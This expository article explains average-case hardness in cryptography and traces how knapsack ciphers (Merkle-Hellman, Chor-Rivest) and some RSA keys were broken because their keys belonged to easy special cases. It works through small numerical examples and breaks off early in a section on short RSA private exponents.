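# Security built on hard problems: how schemes failed because the keys in use were easy

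## What it means for a problem, and for a key, to be hard

Most encryption and digital signatures in use today depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. The user performs an easy operation, but an attacker who wants to undo it without the secret key faces the hard problem. This security lasts only while nobody finds a fast way to solve the problem, and it protects only users whose keys are hard cases of it.

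Since the 1970s, attackers have broken several well-known schemes without making the underlying problem easier in general. The keys in use belonged to a special class for which the problem was easy. Some arguments in AI safety, called intractability arguments, have the same form. They hold that something is safe, or impossible, because the alternative would require solving a hard problem, and they raise the same question of which cases will actually come up.

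### Instances, worst cases and typical cases

In computer science, a problem is a general question with blanks in it, and an instance is the question with the blanks filled in. The knapsack problem, for example, is to find which numbers on a list of whole numbers add up exactly to a given target. One instance has the list 14, 23, 31, 47, 58, 66 and the target 120. Of the 64 possible selections, only 23 + 31 + 66 works. Each additional number doubles the count, so a list of 100 numbers allows about 10^30 selections.

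Another instance of the same problem has the list 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and the target 45. It can be solved without searching because each number exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. The largest number that still fits must therefore be in the answer, which gives 32, then 8, then 4, then 1. A list of 100 such numbers takes more comparisons but is no harder.

A problem has worst-case hardness if no efficient method solves every instance. "Efficient" usually means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length (polynomial time). Impagliazzo (1995) explains in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that a problem with no efficient worst-case algorithm may still be solvable on most instances, or on those that arise in practice. Average-case hardness is the stronger property that no efficient method solves more than a negligible share of instances drawn from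 a stated distribution. Cryptography needs a generator whose instances are almost all hard.

Cryptographers state a scheme's strength as a security level, where k bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^k operations. A machine that performs a trillion operations a second would need about one second for 2^40 operations and about 38,000 years for 2^80. However, averaging the work over all keys can be badly misleading. Suppose one key in a million takes 2^100 operations to break and the rest take none. The mean is about 2^80, even though almost every user's key offers no protection.

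The formal theory, which Leonid Levin began in the 1980s, avoids this trap by measuring, for each time limit T, what share of instances takes longer than T, instead of taking a mean. In Impagliazzo's version, a problem is easy on average if there are an algorithm and a fixed ε > 0 such that, for every T, the algorithm exceeds T on at most a share proportional to n/T^ε of the instances of length n. For such a problem, someone who samples instances at random must do an amount of work comparable to T, up to a fixed power, to find one that takes the solver time T.

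### Reductions and NP-completeness

A reduction is a proof that anyone who can solve problem B can use that solution to solve problem A, so B is at least as hard as A. For example, suppose a machine answers only yes or no when asked whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a target. If such a selection exists, the machine's owner can find it by removing each number in turn and asking whether the remaining list still has a solution. The owner puts a number back only if the answer is no. This takes one question per number, so a list of six numbers takes six questions.

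NP is the class of problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, and P is the class for which some fast method finds the answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for all its instances would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but as of late November 2026 nobody had proved it, though the question dates from 1971 (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). Two days before that article appeared, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers have regarded that result as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would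 not make any cipher secure, because it would show only that NP-complete problems have some hard instances, and a cipher needs its users' keys to be hard instances.

### From a hard problem to a key

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Goldreich, in *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography*, adds that "hard" here means hard on average, and that the existence of such functions would imply P ≠ NP, which is why it remains a conjecture. The standard example is raising a number to a power and taking the remainder after division. Dividing 3^11 by 17 leaves a remainder of 7, which takes only a few multiplications to find. Recovering the exponent 11 from 7 requires trying exponents or using a cleverer method. If a well-chosen prime of a thousand digits replaces 17, no published method for ordinary computers recovers the exponent in a reasonable time.

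If a message is encrypted with a one-way function alone, the intended recipient can't recover it any more easily than an attacker can. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt but only one person decrypt, so it needs a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes an otherwise hard instance easy for its owner. For example, someone who multiplies 613 by 2,017 and publishes the product, 1,236,421, already knows its factors, while everyone else has to search for them.

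The trapdoor restricts which instances can serve as keys. A recipient cannot publish a random knapsack list, because they could not solve it either. *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme* (Shamir and Zippel, 1978) explains that the designer must instead hide a structure in the list that gives its owner a shortcut, while the list still looks random to outsiders. Any regularity that makes the generated instances easier than the general problem can be exploited. A trapdoor is such a regularity, put there on purpose, and the designer hopes that only the owner can exploit it.

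The instances an attacker faces depend on the key generator, the procedure that produces keys, so very little can be inferred about them from the problem's name alone. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) made the generator part of the definition of a public-key system. Its model has three public algorithms: one encrypts, one decrypts, and the generator G turns a random secret string into a pair of keys. The paper treats cracking as a promise problem, a question that comes with a guarantee about its inputs. The guarantee is that G produced the key and that the ciphertext encrypts some message under that key. An attacker's program can therefore break the system even if its output is garbage on every other input.

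The promise also helps designers avoid overestimating a scheme's security. A designer might prove that it is hard to both recognise a genuine key and decrypt messages under it. The scheme is still insecure if a fast program can decrypt whenever the key is genuine, because real attackers have genuine keys.

Producing hard instances together with their solutions is itself a research problem. *On Generating Hard Instances of Problems in NP* considers a user who proves their identity by holding a secret. The public part is a logical formula in true-or-false variables, and the secret is an assignment of values that makes the formula true. The paper gives one generator that is secure against every polynomial-time attacker if any generator is. Nobody has proved that a secure generator exists.

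### Early warnings about NP-hard ciphers

In the late 1970s, NP-complete problems seemed to be the most secure basis available for ciphers, and designers built ciphers on them. The Merkle-Hellman knapsack cipher was among the first. Doubts soon followed, and in *On the Cryptocomplexity of Knapsack Systems*, Shamir (April 1979) called for a complexity theory that was "less worst-case oriented" and that accounted for the extra conditions a problem must meet before it can serve as a cipher. He proposed median complexity as a measure.

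In 1980, Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi presented two ciphers built from the knapsack problem, both NP-hard to crack. They credited Lempel (1979), in *Cryptology in Transition*, with showing that the first, which they described as highly linear, was almost always easy to crack. The proof of NP-hardness and the attack were both correct. Even and Yacobi concluded that NP-hardness was not enough to make a cipher secure. They knew of no other natural problem that was NP-hard yet almost always easy. Their second cipher, a double knapsack, had resisted attack up to then.

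Gilles Brassard objected instead that many ciphers probably cannot be proved NP-hard. The core of the argument is in *A Note on Cryptography and NP∩CoNP-P* (Brassard, Fortune and Hopcroft, 1978). It concerns a function f that anyone can compute quickly and that gives each input a different output of the same length. The question is whether the input that produces a given output n is larger than some number m. Revealing that input proves the answer, whether yes or no, since anyone can apply f to it, check that the result is n, and compare the input with m.

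Questions whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP, so this question lies in both NP and coNP. If such a question were NP-hard, the two classes would be equal, which most researchers do not believe. Yet a fast method of answering it would invert f, because each answer can halve the range in which the input lies. The 1978 report extended this reasoning to modular exponentiation (raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder after division), which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had proposed for cryptography. Brassard (1979) concluded in *A note on the complexity of cryptography* that a proof that breaking such a cipher is NP-complete would imply NP = coNP.

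This became the folklore rule that no cryptography can rest on NP-hard problems. In *On the possibility of basing Cryptography on the assumption that P≠NP*, Goldreich and Goldwasser (1998) re-examined Brassard's 1979 result and found that it depends on two conditions. Encryption must be deterministic, so that a message always gives the same ciphertext under the same key, and every invalid public key must have a short proof that it is invalid. Plain RSA, the best-known cipher built on factoring, meets both conditions. Modern definitions of security require schemes to mix fresh random bits into each ciphertext, so schemes that satisfy them fail the first condition.

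Even and Yacobi had made a broader conjecture, that no promise problem with short proofs for both answers could be NP-hard. This would have ruled out every public-key cipher that is NP-hard to crack, but Even and colleagues had already found a counterexample. The problem is to decide which of two logical formulas can be made true, given the promise that exactly one can. Whichever answer is correct, an assignment that makes that formula true is a short proof of it.

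A program that answers this question could nevertheless be used to decide whether any single formula can be made true. The procedure sets the first variable to 0 in one copy of the formula and to 1 in another, runs the program on both, keeps the copy it picks, and repeats this for each remaining variable. It then checks whether the chosen values make the formula true. If exactly one copy can be made true, the program picks it; if both can, either will do; if neither can, the final check correctly fails. The counterexample is not a cipher, and its discoverers proposed a new conjecture with the same consequence as the old one. In 1998 Goldreich and Goldwasser still considered it an open problem whether P ≠ NP alone could support secure encryption. They also warned that worst-case hardness of recovering the message is much too weak a standard. Worst-case to average-case reductions, which Miklós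 Ajtai introduced for lattices in 1996, are meant to close that gap.

Nobody knows how much usable hardness exists. Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds and illustrated each with a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with problems that Grouse can solve and Gauss cannot. In Algorithmica, P equals NP or nearly so, and Grouse has no chance. In Heuristica, hard instances exist, but Grouse may need a week to find one that takes Gauss a day to solve. In Pessiland, hard instances are plentiful, but nobody can produce one along with its answer, so Grouse cannot solve them either. Minicrypt has one-way functions, which allow signatures and encryption between people who already share a secret, but two strangers cannot agree on a secret over an open line. Hard problems exist in four of the five worlds, but only Cryptomania has public-key cryptography. Impagliazzo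 thought Cryptomania was the closest to reality as far as anyone knew, but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

### Lattices and short vectors

Many attacks on these ciphers, and many of the ciphers meant to replace them, involve lattices. A lattice is the grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, called a basis. For example, the vectors (12, 11) and (19, 18) generate a lattice in the plane. They are about 16 and 26 units long, and their directions differ by less than one degree, so the shape of the grid is hard to see from them.

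Lattice reduction finds a better basis by repeatedly subtracting multiples of one basis vector from another. Subtracting twice (12, 11) from (19, 18) gives (−5, −4). Adding three times (−5, −4) to (12, 11) gives (−3, −1), and subtracting twice (−3, −1) from (−5, −4) gives (1, −2). No further step shortens either vector. The lattice is unchanged, but its basis vectors are now about 3.2 and 2.2 units long and nearly at right angles.

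The short basis makes some problems easy. To find the lattice point nearest to (10, 2), one can write (10, 2) as a combination of the basis vectors and round the coefficients to whole numbers. With the short basis, this gives the correct answer, (10, 1), which is one unit away. With the original basis, it gives (12, 4), which is nearly three times as far away. A short basis can therefore act as a trapdoor, with a long one as the public key.

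Anyone can find the shortest vector of a two-dimensional lattice by hand, but finding it for a general lattice in several hundred dimensions is a hard problem. The LLL algorithm of 1982, named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, finds a fairly short basis in polynomial time in any number of dimensions. Hendrik Lenstra described this basis as "nearly orthogonal" in *Integer Programming and Cryptography* (1984), but the guarantee weakens as the dimension grows.

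Lenstra had come to lattices from a different question, how to tell whether a region contains a point with whole-number coordinates. This is hard for long, thin triangles because they may contain no such point and are too long for anyone to check every candidate nearby. Lenstra stretched the plane until the triangle became equilateral, which skewed the grid, and then reduced the basis of the skewed grid. After this, either the triangle is so large that it must contain a grid point, or at most three lines of grid points cross it and one can check each line in turn.

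Lenstra reported in 1984 that the known attacks on knapsack ciphers relied on Lovász's reduction method and on special properties of cryptographic knapsacks, and that none of them worked on the general knapsack problem.

### Ways for a scheme to fail

A scheme can fail in four main ways while its problem stays hard:

- The trapdoor leaves structure behind. The owner's shortcut has to be somewhere in the key, and an attacker may find it, or find another regularity that the disguise failed to remove.
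- Designers add structure for speed or size. A structured lattice has extra algebraic symmetry, so that a short description can stand for a large basis. The symmetry is public, and an attacker may be able to use it as well.
- The generator has too little randomness. If a device starts from one of only a million possible values, an attacker can run the same public generator on all of them and never touch the hard problem.
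- The sizes are too small. A knapsack list of 100 numbers looks safe, with its 10^30 selections. But if each number has only 32 binary digits, every total fits into 39, a great many selections share each total, and about 2^38 random guesses turn up one that works.

The failure is different when the problem itself proves easier in general. Every key of a given size then loses strength, including those from a faultless generator, and the remedy is a larger key or another problem. For the four failures above, a better generator or better parameters for the same problem may be enough. The two kinds of failure are not always distinct, since a key size that was ample when chosen can become too small as algorithms improve. In 1995, Impagliazzo saw this happening to factoring. Two decades of research had produced no efficient method but had vastly improved the existing ones, and a key of the size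 first guessed to be safe for 20 years had recently been broken.

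## Knapsack ciphers, 1976 to 1998

In the mid-1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford University, were looking for one-way functions. John Gill suggested raising numbers to a power and Donald Knuth suggested multiplying two primes. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, recalls finding a third candidate, the knapsack problem, in a textbook chapter on NP-complete problems. Later in 1976 Ralph Merkle began building a trapdoor into it. The cipher that Merkle and Hellman published in 1978 and RSA were the first two public-key ciphers.

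### How the Merkle-Hellman cipher works

In the Merkle-Hellman cipher, the public key is a list of numbers called weights. The sender writes the message as a string of binary digits, one for each weight, adds up the weights whose digit is 1, and transmits the total. An eavesdropper has to work out which weights were added, which is a knapsack problem, also known as a subset sum problem.

The recipient begins with a superincreasing list, in which each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. To disguise it, the recipient chooses a modulus larger than the sum of the list, here 61, and a multiplier that shares no factor with the modulus, here 17. Multiplying each weight by 17 and taking the remainder after division by 61 gives the public weights 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. In the full cipher, the recipient also shuffles them.

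The message 10110 selects the first, third and fourth weights, so the sender transmits 34 + 58 + 55 = 147. To decrypt, the recipient multiplies by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 17 × 18 = 306, one more than a multiple of 61. Dividing 147 × 18 by 61 leaves a remainder of 23. This is the sum of the selected secret weights, because all the secret weights together total only 56, which is less than 61. The recipient then tries the secret weights from largest to smallest. The largest, 30, is more than 23. Subtracting 14 leaves 9, subtracting 7 leaves 2, 3 is too large, and subtracting 2 leaves 0. So 23 = 2 + 7 + 14, and the message was 10110.

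Merkle and Hellman recommended 100 weights for real use. *The Trapdoor Knapsack* (1979), a chapter of Merkle's thesis, gives the secret weights as about 100 to 200 bits long, and the modulus and public weights as about 202 bits. A 100-bit message becomes a total of up to 209 bits.

These choices guard against simple attacks. If one secret weight were 1, the multiplier would appear among the public weights, and an attacker could try each of them in turn. If each secret weight were twice the one before, nearly every public weight would have a partner equal to its double or to its double minus the modulus. An attacker who subtracted twice each public weight from every other would then get the negative of the modulus about 50 times. Odlyzko gives both examples in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* and concludes that it is easy to build knapsack ciphers that "seem attractive, yet are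 insecure".

### What people believed about it

The main attraction of knapsack ciphers was speed. According to Odlyzko, the basic cipher could run more than 100 times faster than RSA with a 500-bit modulus, mostly because decryption takes one modular multiplication instead of more than 500. However, its public key was about 20,000 bits long, compared with 1,000 for RSA.

The recommended length was based on the best general method of solving knapsacks. That method splits the list in half, computes every possible sum from each half, and looks for two sums, one from each half, that add up to the target. For n weights this takes about n × 2^(n/2) operations, or roughly 2^57 for 100 weights. Merkle's thesis therefore put 100 at the bottom of the usable range. By today's standards 100 weights are too few, however they are disguised, because a machine performing a trillion operations a second would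 need about 31 hours, and a variant by Richard Schroeppel cuts the memory to about 2^25 entries.

*The Trapdoor Knapsack* claimed no proof of security and said that faith in the cipher had to rest "on intuition and on the failure of concerted attempts" to break it. The thesis also raised the possibility that some method might solve trapdoor knapsacks without solving the general problem, which is how the cipher later failed. A footnote argued that finding the message, given that one exists, is as hard as the NP-complete problem, but this holds for arbitrary lists, not for those the key generator produces.

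Merkle placed more trust in an iterated version, in which the recipient disguises the list again as often as desired, with a new modulus and multiplier each time. In his thesis, he gave an example in which no single modular multiplication could replace two, unlike simple letter substitutions, where two in a row amount to one. He concluded that repetition had "totally obscured" the easy list. He judged the iterated knapsack less likely than RSA to have a weak point when used for encryption, though weaker than RSA for signatures. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who broke the basic cipher and later $1,000 for the iterated one.

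Others were suspicious from the start, partly because encryption is only addition. In the example, 51 and 55 are the only odd public weights and the total, 147, is odd, so an eavesdropper learns that exactly one of the second and fourth digits of the message is 1. A good cipher should reveal nothing, although Odlyzko reports that nobody ever turned this leak into an attack.

Merkle and Hellman had invited attackers to start with an easier problem, such as breaking a key whose modulus they knew. If even that failed, users would have a margin of safety. In December 1978 Shamir and Zippel showed that an attack with a known modulus succeeds. In the example, multiplying the second public weight, 51, by 21 and dividing by 61 leaves the first, 34. The disguise multiplied both secret weights by the same number, so 21 times the second secret weight must also leave the first. The first three multiples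 of 21 leave remainders of 21, 42 and 2. The small remainder at the third multiple suggests secret weights of 2 and 3, which give the multiplier. At full size there are about 2^101 multiples to check, but number theory provides fast methods for finding the smallest remainder.

The attack used only the two smallest secret weights. Shamir and Zippel did not know how to use three or more at once, but thought it "dangerous to assume that such an extension is impossible". Their method failed against two rounds of disguise, which they took as support for Merkle and Hellman's belief that repeating the disguise made the cipher stronger.

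### The trace in the public key

In the spring of 1982 Adi Shamir announced an attack on the basic cipher that needed only the public key. It exploits a relation that the disguise cannot remove. Multiplying a public weight by the inverse multiplier gives the secret weight plus a multiple of the modulus; for the first weight, 34 × 18 = 10 × 61 + 2. Because the secret weight, 2, is small, the fractions 10/34 and 18/61 are nearly equal. Every other public weight gives a fraction near 18/61 in the same way.

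| Secret weight | Public weight | Multiples of 61 removed | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 10 | 10/34 ≈ 0.2941 |
| 3 | 51 | 15 | 15/51 ≈ 0.2941 |
| 7 | 58 | 17 | 17/58 ≈ 0.2931 |
| 14 | 55 | 16 | 16/55 ≈ 0.2909 |
| 30 | 22 | 6 | 6/22 ≈ 0.2727 |

18/61 is about 0.2951, and the fractions for the smallest secret weights come closest to it. An attacker sees only the public weights, but because several fractions are close to the same number, they are also close to each other, which severely restricts the unknown multiples. In the example, 15 × 34 and 10 × 51 are both 510, while 17 × 34 = 578 and 10 × 58 = 580. With the recommended sizes, the corresponding products have about 400 binary digits, and their differences have only about 100. Whole numbers that fit this well almost never exist for an arbitrary list, but they do exist for a disguised one, and usually only the right ones fit.

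In a superincreasing list, the sum roughly doubles with each weight, so some weights must be tiny compared with the modulus. The recipient needs a superincreasing list to decrypt, but its tiny weights also bring the fractions close together.

Shamir found the multiples with Hendrik Lenstra's method for deciding whether a region contains a point with whole-number coordinates. Four or five public weights are enough, so the region has only four or five dimensions, no matter how many weights are in the list. The attacker does not know which public weights correspond to the smallest secret weights, but can try every choice of five because the number of choices grows only as the fifth power of the list's length.

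The attacker can use any multiplier and modulus whose ratio is close enough to 18/61, not just the recipient's own pair. In the example, multiplying by 23 modulo 78 turns the public weights into 2, 3, 8, 17, 38, another superincreasing list. The transmitted total, 147, becomes 27 = 2 + 8 + 17, and the message is again 10110. With such a pair, an attacker can read messages about as fast as the owner of the key.

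In analyzing the main step, Shamir assumed without proof that the inequalities from real keys behave like random inequalities that happen to have a solution. His analysis also covered only keys whose modulus has fewer than twice as many bits as the list has weights. The recommended modulus, with 202 bits for 100 weights, is just outside that range.

Jeffrey Lagarias removed both restrictions in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*. He fixed the ratio of message length to ciphertext length and let the number of weights n grow. The attack then runs in polynomial time and fails on at most a fraction c/n of the keys, where the constant c depends on the ratio. The theorem does not give a value for c, so it provides no numerical bound on the failure rate for keys of 100 weights. It also assumes that the secret list is drawn uniformly from all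 superincreasing lists that fit under the modulus, whereas Merkle and Hellman drew each weight from its own interval.

The cipher would have failed even if a few of its keys had resisted attack. Shamir remarked, in a passage Lenstra quotes, that a cryptosystem "becomes useless when most of its keys can be efficiently cryptanalyzed".

### The report that the knapsack problem had fallen

In August 1982 *Scientific American* said that Shamir had broken the cipher by proving that a computer can solve the knapsack problem rapidly. The magazine reasoned that one can rewrite a knapsack as an integer programming problem, the search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. It concluded that Lenstra's algorithm, which solves such problems, must also solve knapsacks.

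Lenstra published a correction in 1984. The rewriting is valid, but it produces one unknown for every weight on the list, and Lenstra's algorithm runs in polynomial time only when the number of unknowns stays fixed. On a general knapsack it would be slower than trying all 2^n selections. Shamir needed only a few unknowns because the keys had a hidden superincreasing list. "Shamir has not found a way to solve the general knapsack problem," Lenstra wrote. He said Shamir had solved only a special type that occurs in cryptography.

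This is the clearest early statement of the difference between breaking a cipher and solving the problem it is named after. If the magazine had been right, there would have been fast methods for every problem in NP, including factoring. In fact, RSA was unaffected, and so were knapsacks without the hidden structure. Howgrave-Graham and Joux (2010) note that Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor later designed schemes that are as hard to break as subset sum is to solve. Those schemes serve purposes that need no trapdoor, so their keys need no hidden easy list.

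Lenstra's algorithm contributed little to practical attacks. Its running time was polynomial but so high that nobody had implemented it. Continued fractions, a much older and simpler tool, were enough to break the basic cipher at its recommended sizes. For harder variants, Leonard Adleman pointed out that the LLL lattice reduction algorithm could replace Lenstra's and was far more efficient.

### Repeated disguises

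Breaking the basic cipher did not break the iterated one, but cryptanalysts broke other variants in the meantime. Ronald Graham and Shamir had independently proposed hiding the easy list in the low-order digits of each secret weight and filling the high-order digits with random bits, so that no secret weight would be small. In 1978 Shamir and Zippel had expected this variant to be safer than the original, but Adleman broke it.

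*Knapsack Public Key Cryptosystems and Diophantine Approximation*, which Lagarias presented at the CRYPTO conference in 1983, showed why iteration could not remove the trace. Lagarias looked at the ratios of several public weights to one of them. In the example, two of these ratios are 51/34 = 1.5 and 58/34 ≈ 1.706. The fractions 15/10 and 17/10 approximate both, with the much smaller denominator 10. Every set of ratios has some common denominator that works moderately well, but for nearly all sets no smaller denominator works unusually well. A disguised superincreasing list does have such a denominator, and it is one of the unknown multiples from Shamir's attack.

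Each extra round of disguise makes the approximation worse, but it remains unusually good if the attacker uses enough ratios. Its quality is roughly R/m, where m is the number of rounds and R is the ratio of message length to ciphertext length, while the best approximation to an ordinary set of d ratios has a quality of about 1/d. The approximation is therefore exceptional when the attacker uses more than m/R ratios. With two rounds and a ciphertext twice as long as the message, the attacker needs more than four ratios, provided the list is long enough. Lagarias stated this as a theorem for almost all choices of moduli and multipliers.

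The rest of the attack was less certain. Lagarias conjectured that lattice reduction would expose the special approximations, and Ernest Brickell and Andrew Odlyzko confirmed this in experiments with two and three rounds. But extracting a usable key from them required solving a further problem involving products of unknowns, which Lagarias could do only for one round. A trick made a six-step attack on two rounds possible. Three of the steps performed well in tests, but one remained untested, and the step containing the trick seemed the most doubtful. Adleman had proposed a different attack on iterated knapsacks, but its assumption did not seem to hold in numerical examples.

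Brickell broke the general iterated cipher in 1984. Like Shamir's attack, his worked because modular multiplication does not completely disguise the easy list, as Odlyzko explains. Breaking a key with 40 rounds took about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. Brickell supported the method with heuristic arguments and a set of broken examples, but did not prove that it almost always works.

Much of the later work also lacked rigorous proof. In *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem*, Odlyzko (1984) broke variants of another Merkle-Hellman cipher and a fast signature scheme of Shamir's. He did not rigorously prove that the attacks worked, but heuristic arguments and tests indicated that they did at practical sizes. A proof would have made no difference to users of these ciphers, since a working program already exposed their keys.

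### Low-density knapsacks

Meanwhile a second line of attack made no use of superincreasing lists. It depended only on how large the weights are compared with their number. The density of a knapsack is

d = n / log2(largest weight),

which is the number of weights divided by the number of binary digits in the largest. The recommended Merkle-Hellman parameters give 100/202, or about 0.5.

When the density is low, the possible totals lie far apart, and a wrong selection rarely comes near the target. Lagarias and Odlyzko, in *Solving Low-Density Subset Sum Problems*, turned the subset sum problem into a lattice problem. In the example, the lattice has one basis vector for each public weight. The vector for the third weight is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −58), where the 1 marks the weight's position on the list and the last entry is the weight with a minus sign. Another basis vector, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 147),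 holds the target. Adding it to the vectors for the first, third and fourth weights cancels the last entry and leaves (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), the message followed by a zero.

This vector is very short. If the weights are large, most other vectors in the lattice are long, because their last entries rarely cancel. The message is then likely to be the shortest vector, and lattice reduction may find it. The algorithm always stops in polynomial time but does not always find a solution. At about the same time, Brickell devised another low-density attack, which appears to break fewer knapsacks.

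Lagarias and Odlyzko proved that the message is the shortest vector for almost all random lists with a density below 0.6463. Coster, Joux and colleagues, in *Improved Low-Density Subset Sum Algorithms*, modified the lattice and raised this threshold to 0.9408. The recommended parameters lie below both thresholds. Each extra round of disguise can add up to seven bits to each weight, which lowers the density further. According to Merkle's thesis, twenty rounds would produce weights of 340 bits, or a density of about 0.29. Adding rounds to protect the cipher from Shamir's attack therefore moved it further into the range of the low-density attack.

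Both thresholds assume that the attacker can find the shortest vector of a lattice, and no known efficient method always does. LLL guarantees only that the vector it finds is longer than the shortest by at most a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension. With that guarantee alone, the proof covers weights whose bit length grows as the square of their number, so 100 weights would have to be roughly 2,000 bits long instead of 202. Joux and Węgrzycki were still working on this gap in *Improving Lagarias-Odlyzko for Subset-sum* (2026).

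In practice, LLL does much better than its guarantee, and in low dimensions it usually finds the shortest vector. Odlyzko therefore advised designers to assume that attackers can find shortest vectors. The thresholds also apply to random lists, not to lists from a key generator. Odlyzko expected cipher keys to be, if anything, more vulnerable, but his argument was also heuristic. In 2010, Howgrave-Graham and Joux described low-density attacks as "a tool of choice" against knapsack ciphers.

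Designers had little room to escape by raising the density. If every string of 100 binary digits is a possible message, all 2^100 selections of weights must have different totals, or the recipient could not tell some messages apart. The weights must be large enough to produce that many totals, which limits the density to about 1.07 and leaves only a narrow range above 0.9408.

Unlike Shamir's result, the low-density results applied however the list of weights was produced. They made a large part of the general problem easy, at least when lattice reduction performs well. The hardest knapsacks, with densities near 1, remained as hard as before. Knapsack ciphers had lower densities because a superincreasing list of 100 weights has to span about 100 binary digits, and Merkle and Hellman had added another 100 digits so that the smallest weights could not be guessed.

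### Chor-Rivest and its parameters

Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest designed a knapsack cipher that avoided both weaknesses and used no superincreasing list, described in *A Knapsack-Type Public Key Cryptosystem Based on Arithmetic in Finite Fields*. Its public weights are disguised logarithms, so adding them corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. The recipient converts the total back into a product and factors it to find which weights the sender used.

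The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of elements that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In a field with p^h elements, where p is a prime or a prime power, each element can be written as a polynomial with h coefficients. The key contains p weights, and each message corresponds to a choice of exactly h of them. In the main example, p = 197 and h = 24. This restriction keeps the number of messages far below 2^197, so totals can remain distinct at a higher density. By the definition above, the density is about 1.08, which is above both low-density thresholds.

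Chor and Rivest estimated that, among the attacks they knew, a careful search for one message in their main example would take more than 2^58 operations, and the best method of recovering the key about 2^60. Odlyzko tried the low-density attack on a smaller key, with p = 103 and h = 12, but LLL failed to find the selected weights even when there were only five. Chor and Rivest nevertheless closed their analysis with "A Word of Caution", urging readers to look for undiscovered weaknesses. When Odlyzko wrote his survey of the field's rise and fall, Chor-Rivest was one of the few knapsack ciphers that had not been broken. Better lattice reduction reduced the scheme's security margin in 1995, when Claus-Peter Schnorr and Horst Hörner showed that a single workstation could break keys with p = 151 and h = 16 within a few days.

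In 1998 Serge Vaudenay broke the cipher for all the parameters that Chor and Rivest had proposed. *Cryptanalysis of the Chor-Rivest Cryptosystem* describes his attack, which exploits the choice of h without using lattices or attacking the subset sum problem. To make a key, the recipient must compute 197 logarithms in the field, which is generally very hard. Chor and Rivest therefore chose fields in which it is feasible. Values of h such as 24 and 25, which have small factors, tend to give such fields. Even so, key generation for the main example took about eight hours on a 1980s computer.

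When h has factors, however, the field contains smaller fields. The field with 197^24 elements contains fields with 197, 197^2, 197^3 and 197^6 elements, among others, and each of them contains a value related to a secret element of the key. In the smallest field, an attacker has at most 196 candidates for that value. Each value found reduces the number of candidates in the next larger field, and reaching the value in the field with 197^6 elements takes at most about 78,000 trials in total. The attacker can then compute a complete secret key. Testing a candidate is quick because Chor-Rivest publishes a weight for every element of the smallest field, and a certain sum over all of them must equal zero. Lenstra had suspected in 1991 that publishing the full set was a weakness.

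The attack takes about 2^29 operations in total for the main example, an exponent half as large as Chor and Rivest had estimated for the best attacks. Vaudenay proved the algebraic relations behind the method. He expected on heuristic grounds that wrong candidates would almost never pass the test, and the implementation bore this out. On an old laptop, it recovered the secret key from the public key in about 15 minutes, less time than it took to compute the public key from the secret key.

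Vaudenay broke Chor-Rivest for only some choices of parameters. The suggested repair was to make both p and h prime and to withhold some of the weights. But it was then unclear how to keep the density high enough to resist lattice attacks while letting the recipient compute the logarithms.

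## RSA keys that were easy to factor, 1990 to 2026

RSA has outlasted the knapsack ciphers, but researchers have recovered hundreds of thousands of RSA private keys without any advance in general factoring methods. Some of these keys had extra structure that designers added to make RSA faster, and others came from devices that generated keys with too little randomness.

### How RSA works

To make an RSA key, the owner chooses two primes, p and q, and publishes their product N, called the modulus. If p is 17 and q is 19, the modulus is 323. The owner also publishes an exponent e, here 5, and computes a private exponent d such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Here (p − 1)(q − 1) is 16 × 18 = 288, and d is 173, because 5 × 173 = 3 × 288 + 1.

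To encrypt the number 2, a sender raises it to the fifth power, divides by 323 and keeps the remainder, 32. To decrypt it, the owner raises 32 to the 173rd power, divides by 323 and keeps the remainder, 2. For a digital signature, the owner applies the private exponent, 173, first, and anyone can check the result with the public exponent, 5.

Anyone who can split 323 into 17 and 19 can compute 16 × 18 = 288 and then the private exponent, 173. Factoring the modulus is the most efficient known way to find the private exponent of a sound key. *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, 2012) reported that nobody had yet publicly factored a well-generated 1,024-bit modulus. A modulus is well-generated if its owner chose both primes at random from all primes of the right size, independently of everyone else. The weak keys in this section all broke this condition, except in the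 earliest case, where the private exponent was unusual.

### Short private exponents

Decryption time grows with the length of d. In a 2,048-bit key, d normally has about 2,048 bits, so a 300-bit d would make decryption roughly seven times faster, which is useful on a smartcard with a slow processor. The designer can choose a short d first and then compute the matching e, which is about as long as N.

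In 1990 Michael Wiener showed that an attacker can compute the private exponent d from an RSA public key if d is less than about one third of N^(1/4), where N is the modulus, and the two primes have similar sizes. For a 2,048-bit modulus, this covers every d of up to about 510 bits. The attack works even though no one could try 2^510 exponents one by one.

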